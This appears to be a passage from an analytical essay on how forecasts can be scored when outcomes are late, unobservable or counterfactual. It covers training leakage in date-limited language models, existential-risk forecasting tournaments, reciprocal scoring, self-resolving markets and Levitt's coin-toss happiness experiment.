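A date limit on the training text doesn't exclude all later material. An old book may have a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. Talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version described Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a long-running series that the library had dated by its first volume.

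They also measured how common such leaks are, using 1,744 events that a modern model could recall. Under the stricter of two marking rules, the chat version of Talkie correctly described and dated 34.5% of the events from before its cutoff and none from after it. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 6.2% before and 0.1% after. These results are encouraging, but a model that can recall only 6% of the events from before its cutoff may also have learned later facts that the test doesn't reveal.

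Even rare leaks could do a lot of damage here, because the events most likely to leak are famous ones, such as the Second World War, that decided many of the period's long-range questions.

Later stages of training can also introduce modern knowledge. Levine's team used a modern Claude model to judge Talkie's answers and another to converse with it. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by building the answers in their training examples almost entirely from words in the old source texts.

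Starting with an ordinary model from a few years ago is easier but less reliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers publish cutoff dates to guide users and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. If only outcomes after its release count, a model released in 2020 could be tested on about six years of them, far short of 25.

The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. Someone writing in 2026 might ask a 1930 model whether Germany would split into two states by 1955. Few people in 1930 would have thought to ask that, and the writer asks only because it happened. A model trained on many such questions would learn that strange-sounding events usually occur. Tetlock's questions don't have this problem because he wrote them before the events. A program could reduce the problem by asking the same question about every state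 on a 1930 map.

### Many questions about the same few events

The Second World War alone settled the fate of dozens of borders. A model that expected upheaval would have done well on all of them, but this would be closer to one success than to dozens. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, a thousand questions are worth about 20, and no number of questions from the same period can be worth more than 1/0.05, which is also 20. Reaching the roughly 340 independent questions in the opening section's example would require a correlation below 0.003.

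Using several starting dates helps a little. But only four full 25-year periods have passed since 1913, unless the periods overlap and share events.

Economic data show the same difficulty at much shorter horizons. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested whether already knowing later events helps models when they read American central bank documents from 2000 to 2026. Most modern models remembered which years had strong growth, but any resulting improvement in their estimates of current growth was too small to detect with so few economic outcomes. Models that could not have known the answer could still reach an AUC of 0.64 on past growth from the date alone, because some eras tend to have more growth than others. A long-range forecaster could earn rewards in the same way, by learning what sort of period it was in.

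Smaller questions might work better. Researchers could ask whether each of several thousand towns would double in population, or whether each company on a stock exchange would survive for 25 years. Wars and depressions affect towns and companies too, but local causes matter more, so the outcomes should be less closely linked. Training on these questions could teach a model how often things last and how fast uncertainty grows. It would help less with predicting which states will build nuclear weapons.

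### A changed world

A model trained only on pre-1930 text has no examples from which to learn to forecast the spread of nuclear weapons, because physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie, one such model, produced answers in which a second world war was unlikely and 2026 still had steamships, railways and penny novels. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that another user got it to predict a world war in 1936. These answers are weak evidence of its forecasting skill, because a proper test would involve asking for probabilities and repeating each question many times.

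The larger worry is that lessons from one period will be wrong in the next. Suppose 60% of disputed borders moved in the training period, and a model learned to give each one a 60% chance. From 1997 to 2022, the rate on Tetlock's questions was 23%. Forecasting 60% instead of 23% would add (0.60 − 0.23)², or about 0.14, to the model's average Brier score, which is nearly as much as the 0.15 that Tetlock's forecasters scored in total at 25 years. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar concern about shorter periods, that a model may do badly in an economic downturn its training didn't prepare it for.

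Researchers could test whether forecasting skill carries over from one period to the next by taking a model whose training data ends in 1913 and rewarding it for accurate forecasts of events up to 1938. They would then give this model and a copy without the forecasting training the same information up to 1938, with nothing later leaking in, and compare their forecasts of the next 25 years. If the trained model did better, that would be some evidence that it had learned more than patterns specific to the first period.

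A model with a later cutoff forecasts from a world more like the present one, but there are fewer outcomes to learn from. A model whose text ends in 2000 could answer almost the same weapons questions Tetlock asked in 1997. India and Pakistan had already tested their weapons by 2000, so only North Korea would count as a yes over the next 25 years.

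## Forecasts to 2100, including questions no one may be left to score

Few people who make forecasts about 2100 will live to see the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute collected many such forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 *superforecasters*, who had outstanding records on short-range questions in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams and answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends.

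By mid-2025, 38 of the questions, or 22%, had resolved. The next group comes due in 2030, and others in 2050 and 2100. Some questions cover the same event by each of those dates. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for three of them. The experts in this table are AI specialists.

| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
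| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists | Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| | AI experts (only five) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

### What the first 38 answers showed

AI progressed faster than superforecasters or experts expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. Across this result and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave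 the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

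Over all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be luck. This may be partly because the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A different mix of questions could have put either group ahead.

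Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations worse than the typical participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

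The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Their success is weak evidence of how well they would forecast to 2100. A rule that assumed no change would give human extinction a zero chance every year, and would score perfectly until extinction happened.

### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about 2100

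Ideally, the institute would have used the resolved questions to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. Every correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

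The first 38 answers give little help in choosing between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI, because they don't clearly support either group. A clear difference in accuracy could have served as a substitute measure for an answer that won't arrive until 2100.

This doesn't mean that short-range skill is useless for long-range forecasting. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, and this hides real relationships. Suppose luck accounts for three-quarters of the differences in scores, and the true correlation between skill and belief is 0.3. The correlation that researchers would then expect to see is

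0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the study could have missed a modest link, though probably not a strong one.

The participants were also all chosen for their expertise or their record, and this kind of selection can hide how much a trait matters. Being tall helps a great deal in basketball, for example, but height is a poor guide to ability among professional players.

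The researchers could also only compare accuracy with belief, because nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 1%. Four skilled forecasters say 0.8%, 0.9%, 1.1% and 1.2%, while four unskilled ones say 0.1%, 0.1%, 1.9% and 1.9%. Both groups average 1%, so skill and belief are uncorrelated, even though the skilled group's estimates are much closer to the best one. A zero correlation therefore shows only that skilled forecasters don't tend to give higher or lower estimates than unskilled ones, not that skill fails to carry over.

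Good evidence suggests that forecasting skill is real over short horizons. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes it as a stable trait, since people with a record of high accuracy tend to keep it. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that a short test can predict more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere. For longer horizons, there is little more than a hint in Tetlock's 25-year study that people who do well early stay accurate for longer.

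Judging forecasts of AI risk by the AI questions alone would favor the more worried group, which did better on them. But the four AI results reflect the same trend, so they are closer to one success than to four, and rapid progress is only part of the case for extinction. Participants also argued about whether an AI system would have any reason to kill everyone and whether it could reach people in remote places, and a medal in mathematics doesn't settle either question.

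A survey after the tournament suggests that those arguments matter more than the pace of progress. Among respondents, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts, about a ninefold difference. Hadshar's co-authors asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much, would arrive by 2070. The medians rose to 1% and 6%, still a sixfold difference. Even if a question settled when AGI would arrive, most of the disagreement would therefore remain.

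*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most concerned about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. When two sides expect much the same in the next three years, what happens in those years can't show which side is right about the next 78. Questions that resolve soon and on which the two sides disagree would be more useful.

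The 2030 questions will test forecasts made about eight years ahead, on topics including the cost of green hydrogen, global temperature, and the number of international health emergencies that kill at least 10,000 people. The institute plans to check whether people who do well on those questions have different views about long-term risks from the rest. The 2030 extinction question will add almost nothing to this check, because both groups considered extinction by then extremely unlikely.

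### Asking a named person to decide

Forecasters could agree about every AI system in 2030 and still disagree about whether AGI existed. The tournament avoided this by asking whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on the dangers of advanced AI, would say that AGI existed. This question is easier to resolve because people can check what Bostrom has said, but it requires forecasters to predict his judgement as well as the technology.

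Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has a 10% chance of existing by 2030. Bostrom has a 60% chance of affirming it if it does, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The right forecast is then

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 7.8%

If Bostrom affirms AGI, this forecast gets a bad score, but the score can't show whether the forecaster misjudged the technology or the man.

Forecasts of whether Bostrom will say AGI exists can differ from forecasts of whether it will exist. The superforecasters' median chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 was about 21%. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the later survey, which defined AGI in terms of human labour, gave only a 13% chance that it would exist by 2070. They may have expected Bostrom to apply a looser standard. But only about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, compared with 78 for the survey, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy.

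Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so a question with that deadline needs a rule for who decides after his death. The institute later used a panel instead. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes a question about whether more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecast was 2050. A panel can replace members who die, and one person's odd opinion matters less. But its members are forecasting their own future votes, which gives them some power to make their forecasts come true.

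Forecasters in the tournament also estimated when a single AI system would meet four written criteria: pass a two-hour Turing test against a questioner trying to expose it, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Superforecasters' median date was 2060 and AI experts' was 2046. These criteria leave less to anyone's judgement, but they depend on someone running all four tests. If nobody ran the Atari test, for example, the question could remain unresolved even after an AI system had replaced most office workers.

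### When a yes leaves nobody to score it

An extinction question can be perfectly precise and still reward dishonesty. If humanity survives, someone can score the forecast. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to pay the forecasters who saw it coming. Let q be the chance of extinction that a forecaster believes, and p the chance that they state. If only survival leads to a score, the expected Brier penalty is

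(1 − q) × p²

The expected penalty for forecasting extinction with probability p is smallest when p is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. A model trained only on resolved extinction questions would also learn to forecast zero, because every one of them would have resolved as no.

Metaculus' rule of annulling questions that can resolve only one way doesn't help here, since it would leave no forecasts to score at all.

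Alternatively, a sceptic could pay a worried forecaster $100 today and collect a larger sum in 2100 if humanity survives. But a 3% extinction risk spread over 78 years justifies only about 0.04 percentage points of extra interest a year. Ordinary changes in interest rates, and doubts about whether heirs would honour the debt, would matter far more.

Even if a neutral observer could record the answer, it would reveal very little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true chance of extinction caused by AI is 3% or 0.38%. If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, the chance that the lower figure was right rises to

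0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%

So 78 years of waiting would move this person's opinion by less than one percentage point.

The question about AI killing more than 10% of people is a partial substitute for the extinction question, because survivors could score it. The chance of extinction is the chance of such a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it then kills almost everyone else. That second probability is roughly 18% for the superforecasters (0.38 / 2.13) and 25% for the AI experts. A catastrophe with many survivors would help to test the first part of the forecast, but it would be only a single data point.

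### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good early proxies are hard to find. One response is to score forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of against events.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Suppose the other team's median for some risk is 2%. A forecast of 3% has a penalty of 0.01², or 0.0001, while a forecast of 12% has a penalty of 0.1², or 0.01, which is 100 times as large. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and look for the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

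Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also win without doing any research. Karger and Monrad's team give an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. A careless guess is zero, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If all three say zero, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect to reach the same answer if they do it too, they can win only by doing the modelling themselves.

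The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, asking them ten questions about 30 June 2021, on subjects such as oil prices, vaccinations and the temperature in New York. They told one group that prizes would go to those with the best Brier scores, and another that they would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, prizes went to people drawn at random.

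| Group | Median error on best estimates | Median error on full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against events | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Errors are in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, and lower is better. The full ranges combine five estimates per question, from low to high. On best estimates, scoring people against superforecasters worked about as well as scoring them against events. On full ranges it did slightly worse, though still better than random prizes. But these questions all resolved within a month and had plenty of data. The result shows that people will work to predict a panel, but it doesn't show that the panel's forecasts for 2100 would be any good.

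### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, so a group can score well by agreeing on something false. In August 2020, the researchers asked two teams of about a dozen top forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how 13 policies would change the number. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast of deaths without new policies was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000.

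The error of about 99,000 deaths was more than twice the largest effect the teams predicted for any policy. The true figure, 379,000, was near their own 75th percentile, so the error wasn't absurd. But reciprocal scoring would have given a better score to a forecaster who said 280,000 than to one who said 379,000. The similar rankings are also weaker evidence than they look, because both teams could read the same epidemiological models.

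A forecaster who disagrees with the panel has a reason to hide it. Someone who believes a risk is 3% but expects the other team to say 1% earns the most by saying 1%. In a survey after the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, though by only 15% on average.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from a panel with a strong record. They also recommend large teams, so that hardly any useful information stays private. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Organisers can keep membership anonymous and use more than two teams to stop friends on different teams from agreeing on their answers in advance.

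These replies work best for short-range questions. No panel has a track record on forecasts to 2100, and forecasters can find an article without being persuaded by it. The participants in the tournament had mostly heard each other's arguments about AI and still disagreed.

For dates after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for correctly predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. It asked for their own forecasts separately, so someone with an unusual opinion could state it honestly and still earn a good score. But nothing directly rewarded participants for giving their honest forecasts, which were what the organisers wanted.

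People who were good at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score, the median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, though this top fifth was only five people. Hadshar notes that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range forecasts, which is some reason to trust the lower estimates. But superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and both groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts, so they may already know each other's views.

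Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. People who assume that others share their views will get poor reciprocal scores whenever they are in a minority, even if they are right.

A reciprocal score could train a model today on questions about 2100, but it would reward the model for matching a panel's forecasts rather than for predicting the outcome. What the model learned would therefore depend on the panel. It would learn to put the chance of extinction caused by AI at about 0.4% if the panel were superforecasters, or 3% if they were AI experts.

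### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes using a market's last forecast as the answer. People forecast one at a time, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. It then pays most participants according to how far they moved the forecast towards the final one, and pays the last few a flat fee.

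If someone changes the forecast from s to p, and the final forecast is r, the payment is

r × ln(p / s) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − s))

Suppose the market is at 50% and a forecaster with new evidence moves it to 70%. The forecaster earns about 0.17 if the market closes at 80% and loses about 0.17 if it closes at 40%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so people can't all make money by agreeing on a number and never changing it.

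The flat fee prevents a form of manipulation. When a score depends on matching a later forecaster, people have a reason to push that forecaster towards certainty. Under the logarithmic score used here, someone who says 50% gets −0.69 if the later forecaster also says 50%, but someone who says 90% gets −0.43 if the later forecaster says 85%, although they agree less closely. Exaggerating can therefore raise a forecaster's score if the next person believes it. It stops helping when enough later forecasters add their own evidence, which outweighs the false report. The market therefore doesn't use the final forecast to score anyone too close to the end.

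Nobody knows who will be last. If the market has a 2% chance of closing after each forecast and the last ten people get the flat fee, a forecaster has a 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, chance of receiving a scored payment, so even the person who turns out to be last has a reason to be careful.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that a self-resolving market is a bubble, because its prices never have to match anything outside it. The review describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organisers settled it on final prices because the replications took too long, but its accuracy is not evidence for self-resolving markets, since the traders had expected real results to decide their payments. Srinivasan and colleagues partly answer the objection by proving that honesty is each person's best policy if everyone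 else is honest and enough independent evidence arrives later. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing on real forecasters.

The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same *prior*, meaning the same probabilities before seeing any private evidence. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that the method can't guarantee honesty without a shared prior. In theory, rational people who share one will end up agreeing if they exchange opinions for long enough. The tournament's participants argued for four months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, and neither side moved the other much, which is a sign that they didn't share a prior. In a self-resolving market on extinction caused by AI, the most profitable forecast could therefore depend on who happened to forecast last. It could be about 0.4% if that was a typical superforecaster and 3% if it was a typical AI expert.

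## Life decisions settled by a coin toss: measuring the choice not taken

Six months after leaving a job, a shop manager has a new salary, new colleagues and a fair idea of how life is going. Whether leaving was the better choice is still unresolved, because nobody knows how those six months would have gone in the old job.

### Why the result doesn't settle the question

Let Y(1) be the manager's happiness, out of ten, six months after leaving, and Y(0) their happiness on the same date if they had stayed. The effect of leaving is Y(1) − Y(0). If the manager leaves and reports a 7, we observe only Y(1). Leaving was a good choice if Y(0) is 5 and a mistake if it is 8.

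We can't observe how the same person's life would have gone had they chosen differently. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name they trace to Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes it as a logical limit, not just a statistical one, so a longer survey or a more detailed diary wouldn't remove it.

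The obvious way to estimate how someone who quit a job would have fared by staying is to look at a similar person who stayed. In the economist Steven Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2021), a study of people who couldn't decide, those who quit their jobs were 1.9 points happier on a ten-point scale six months later than those who stayed. The gap remained after Levitt allowed for age, income and other recorded differences. But some people may have quit because they already had a better offer, and they might have been happier anyway. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) points out that even two people with identical recorded traits can respond differently to the same change.

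### Twenty-two thousand coin tosses

Levitt avoided the problem of who chooses to quit by letting chance influence the choice. In an interview for a University of Chicago podcast, he traces the idea to Stephen Dubner, his co-author on the *Freakonomics* books. Dubner had argued on their podcast that people don't quit enough, though Levitt thought he had no evidence for this. Dozens of listeners then wrote in to say they had quit their jobs, and Levitt realised that such a responsive audience could help him test Dubner's claim.

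In January 2013 Steven Levitt opened a website for people struggling with a decision. Visitors chose a question, rated their current happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. The site then tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long. (In this section, "heads" always means the change.) Over about a year the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and 1,203 about going back to school.

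Levitt surveyed participants after two months and again after six, and received 13,935 completed surveys the first time and 8,159 the second. The second number is lower partly because the study ended before 3,655 people were due their second survey. About 30% of participants had also named a friend or relative, and Levitt asked that person what the participant had done and how happy the participant seemed. To encourage replies, Freakonomics held a prize draw for a trip, cash and books.

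If everyone had ignored the coin, about half of their actions would have matched it by chance. On decisions that outside raters considered important, such as quitting a job, 56.1% matched at two months and 55.8% at six. With equal numbers of heads and tails, a 56.1% match means that heads made people more likely to change by

2 × 56.1 − 100 = 12.2 percentage points

The coin had about three times as much influence on less important decisions, such as going on a diet.

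### From the toss to the effect of the change

Before the toss, the people who will get heads and those who will get tails differ only by chance, including in their job offers and in private doubts that no survey recorded. If the heads group is happier six months later by more than chance can explain, the toss must have led to the difference.

Levitt assumes that the toss affected happiness only through what people did. The effect of a change is then the difference in average happiness between the two groups, divided by the difference in how many people changed. For important decisions at six months, his estimates imply that heads raised average happiness by about 0.24 points, and they put the rise in the share of people who changed at 11.2 percentage points, after allowing for recorded traits. This gives

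0.241 / 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points

The division is needed because about eight in nine people would have done the same thing whichever way the coin landed. They add nothing to the gap in happiness, so all of it comes from the remaining one in nine, and the 2.15 points is an average for that group.

Dividing by such a small number also magnifies any fault in the assumption. If getting heads cheered people up by 0.05 points on average, whatever they then did, the estimate would rise by 0.05 / 0.112, or about 0.45 points. The method also assumes that nobody reacts against the coin, but some people toss a coin to see whether the result disappoints them, and do the opposite if it does.

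### How precise the estimates are

The table gives Levitt's results at six months. The third column compares people who changed with people who didn't, and the fourth uses the coin toss to estimate the effect of the change itself.

| Decision | Extra people who changed after heads | Gap in happiness between changers and others | Estimated effect of changing | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
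| All important decisions | 11.2% | 1.01 | 2.15 | 0.88 to 3.43 |
| Less important decisions | 29.5% | 0.19 | −0.08 | −0.46 to 0.30 |
| Quit a job | 7.0% | 1.89 | 5.20 | 0.67 to 9.74 |
| End a relationship | 15.7% | 0.28 | 2.70 | 0.23 to 5.17 |
| Go back to school | 13.3% | 0.95 | 0.01 | −2.50 to 2.52 |
| Start a business | 7.7% | 0.52 | 5.26 | −5.93 to 16.44 |

Some of these intervals are wider than the happiness scale, which spans only nine points, from 1 to 10. The worst case is the two-month result for moving house. Getting heads raised the share of people who moved by only 0.4 percentage points. Dividing the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by that number produced an estimated gain of 56 points, with a standard error of 451.

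The usual confidence intervals are also too narrow when a lottery changes few people's behaviour. Researchers normally treat an estimate as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, 2020) raises that threshold when there is weaker evidence that the lottery changed behaviour at all.

Levitt's result for all important decisions together passes the stricter test, with a ratio of 3.3 against a required 2.2 or so. The results for quitting a job (2.25 against about 6.7) and ending a relationship (2.1 against about 2.8) do not pass. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that important changes helped on average, but not that quitting a job did.

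The answer also depends on when Levitt asked and what he asked. At two months, the estimated effect of important changes on happiness was 0.55 points, with an interval from −0.42 to 1.52, so there was no clear gain. But in the same survey, making the change raised people's rating of whether they had decided correctly by 0.46, on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). Advice to change would therefore look good if judged by whether people thought they had decided correctly, but the result would be unclear if it were judged by happiness. Whether self-reported happiness is the right standard is a further question, which comes up again in the case of having a child.

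### Who answered, and whether they told the truth

Levitt lists three groups of possible biases. The first is that his participants were unusual. Most had come through *Freakonomics* and its social media. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and they liked the idea of tossing a coin over a serious decision. They may also have been bad at making changes unaided. Levitt doubts that this explains the result, because people who had put off an obviously good change should have felt better within two months. This only partly answers the concern, because a new job or the end of a relationship can take longer than that to make someone happier.

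The second is missing replies. Levitt used the friends' reports to compare response rates. At six months, 75% of the people whose friends said they had followed the coin returned the survey, compared with 68% of those whose friends said they hadn't. He calculates that this difference could account for 25–30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions.

The happiness estimate would be at greater risk of bias if happy people were especially likely to reply after heads and unhappy people after tails. Levitt found no sign of this for important decisions, though he did find it for less important ones at six months. His check rests on fewer than 500 people and has a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points, so it could easily miss a bias of five percentage points. Suppose half of each group is happy and scores an average of four points higher than the other half. Unhappy people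 reply 65% of the time after either result, but happy people reply 75% of the time after tails and 80% after heads. That difference alone would add nearly 0.6 points to the estimated effect of changing.

The third is that participants might not tell the truth. At two months, 61% claimed to have followed the coin on important decisions, compared with 57% according to their friends. At six months the two figures were nearly equal. False claims would make the effect of changing look smaller, because they inflate the divisor in Levitt's estimate. Friends also reported about the same gap in happiness between participants who made a change and those who didn't as the participants themselves did. But too few friends replied to repeat the coin-based estimate with their answers, so their reports support only the simple comparison, not the causal estimate.

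### How many people it takes to grade the advice

Suppose an adviser wants to know whether undecided people do better after hearing "change" or "stay". Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives the number of people needed in each group as

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

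where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared Over D-squared*, rounds the 15.7 up to 16 so that people can remember it. A difference of 0.5 standard deviations needs about 63 people per group. A difference of 0.1 needs about 1,570.

This assumes that everyone follows the advice. If heads changes the behaviour of only 12.2% of people, and changing is worth 0.5 standard deviations to them, the two groups differ by only 0.122 × 0.5 = 0.061 standard deviations. The adviser then needs

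15.7 / 0.061² ≈ 4,200 people per group

or about 8,400 in all. As the World Bank's *Power Calculations 101* explains, the required sample grows with the inverse square of the share of people whose behaviour shifts. Here that makes it 67 times as large.

| Value of the change, in standard deviations | Everyone follows the advice | Advice shifts 30.6% of people | Advice shifts 12.2% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
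| 0.5 | 63 | 670 | 4,200 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 4,200 | 26,300 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 16,700 | 105,000 |

The middle figure of 30.6% comes from participants who told Levitt beforehand that they would probably follow the coin. Recruiting only such people would make the experiment much cheaper, but the result would apply only to people willing to follow a coin toss. McKenzie, who wrote the World Bank guide, adds that the sample may not need to grow by the full amount if the people who act on an offer are the ones it helps most.

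Levitt had 2,874 usable six-month answers about important decisions. With a standard error of 0.65, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if changing was worth at least 2.8 × 0.65, or about 1.8 points. Statistically significant estimates from an experiment this small tend to be too large. If changing jobs were really worth one point, Levitt's estimate would still have had to reach 4.5 points, or 1.96 standard errors above zero, to be statistically significant. His estimate of 5.2 points is therefore probably much too high, even if quitting does help.

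### Grading a policy and grading an answer

Experiments like this can measure how much good a policy of advising does, such as recommending the change whenever people can't decide about something important. The right measure is the 0.24-point gap between the heads and tails groups, not the 2.15 points, because the policy's overall effect depends on everyone who received the advice, including the many who ignored it. An adviser who made the same recommendation more persuasively would get more people to follow it, so the result would be different.

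A single answer is much harder to grade. Suppose changing raises happiness by 0.5 standard deviations on average and happiness follows a bell curve. If one undecided person changes and a similar one doesn't, the person who changed will be happier about 64% of the time. An outcome reward based on that pair would favor the worse advice in more than a third of cases.

Comparing the same person before and after a decision doesn't help much either. Among Levitt's participants, the correlation between happiness at two months and at six months was only 0.465. At that correlation, the typical change in one person's score over those four months is nearly three-quarters of the typical difference between two people, so a rise after a decision could easily have come from something else.

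Even a perfect experiment with a million people would not reveal how the advice turned out for each of them. Suppose 50% of those who stay in their jobs are content a year later, compared with 60% of those who leave. Leaving might have made 10% of people content and harmed nobody, or it might have made 50% content and another 40% discontented. The data would be the same in both cases, because no one is observed both staying and leaving. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) makes this point about medical and social trials, where the chance that a treatment harms someone also stays hidden. It proposes simulating the missing outcome, but the simulation can't be checked for any one person because that outcome never happened.

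An adviser can instead average over people of one kind, such as parents in their forties with savings. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) notes that the result is still an average, which overlooks differences within the group. The adviser would also need 84,000 people to study ten kinds if each kind needs its own experiment of 8,400.

A company that trains an AI adviser could collect samples of this size. It could randomly assign users to two versions of the adviser and reward the version whose users later do better. The reward would apply to everything that version told thousands of people, with no indication of which answers had helped. A forecasting model gets far more information from each outcome, because the outcome can be compared directly with the probability the model gave.

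### What an adviser can learn from the coin

Based on his results, Levitt recommends in the press release *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (Oxford University Press, 2020) that people who can't decide choose the option that brings change. In the Chicago interview, he says this rule should guide everyone's life and that people who got heads were happier across essentially every decision.

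His published figures support a narrower claim. Less important changes had no detectable effect on happiness, and the estimate for going back to school was close to zero. A World Economic Forum article (2016) limits the advice to people so unhappy with a job or relationship that they would leave it because of a coin toss. That fits the method better, since it estimates the effect for people whose choice the coin decided.

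If an adviser knows only that someone is torn over an important decision, Levitt's average is a reason to lean towards change. But the shop manager can usually add more, such as how long the family could live on its savings and whether another job is available. Any of these facts could outweigh a two-point average from other people's lives. If the manager firmly prefers to stay, the experiment has little bearing on the question, because Levitt deliberately recruited people without a firm preference.

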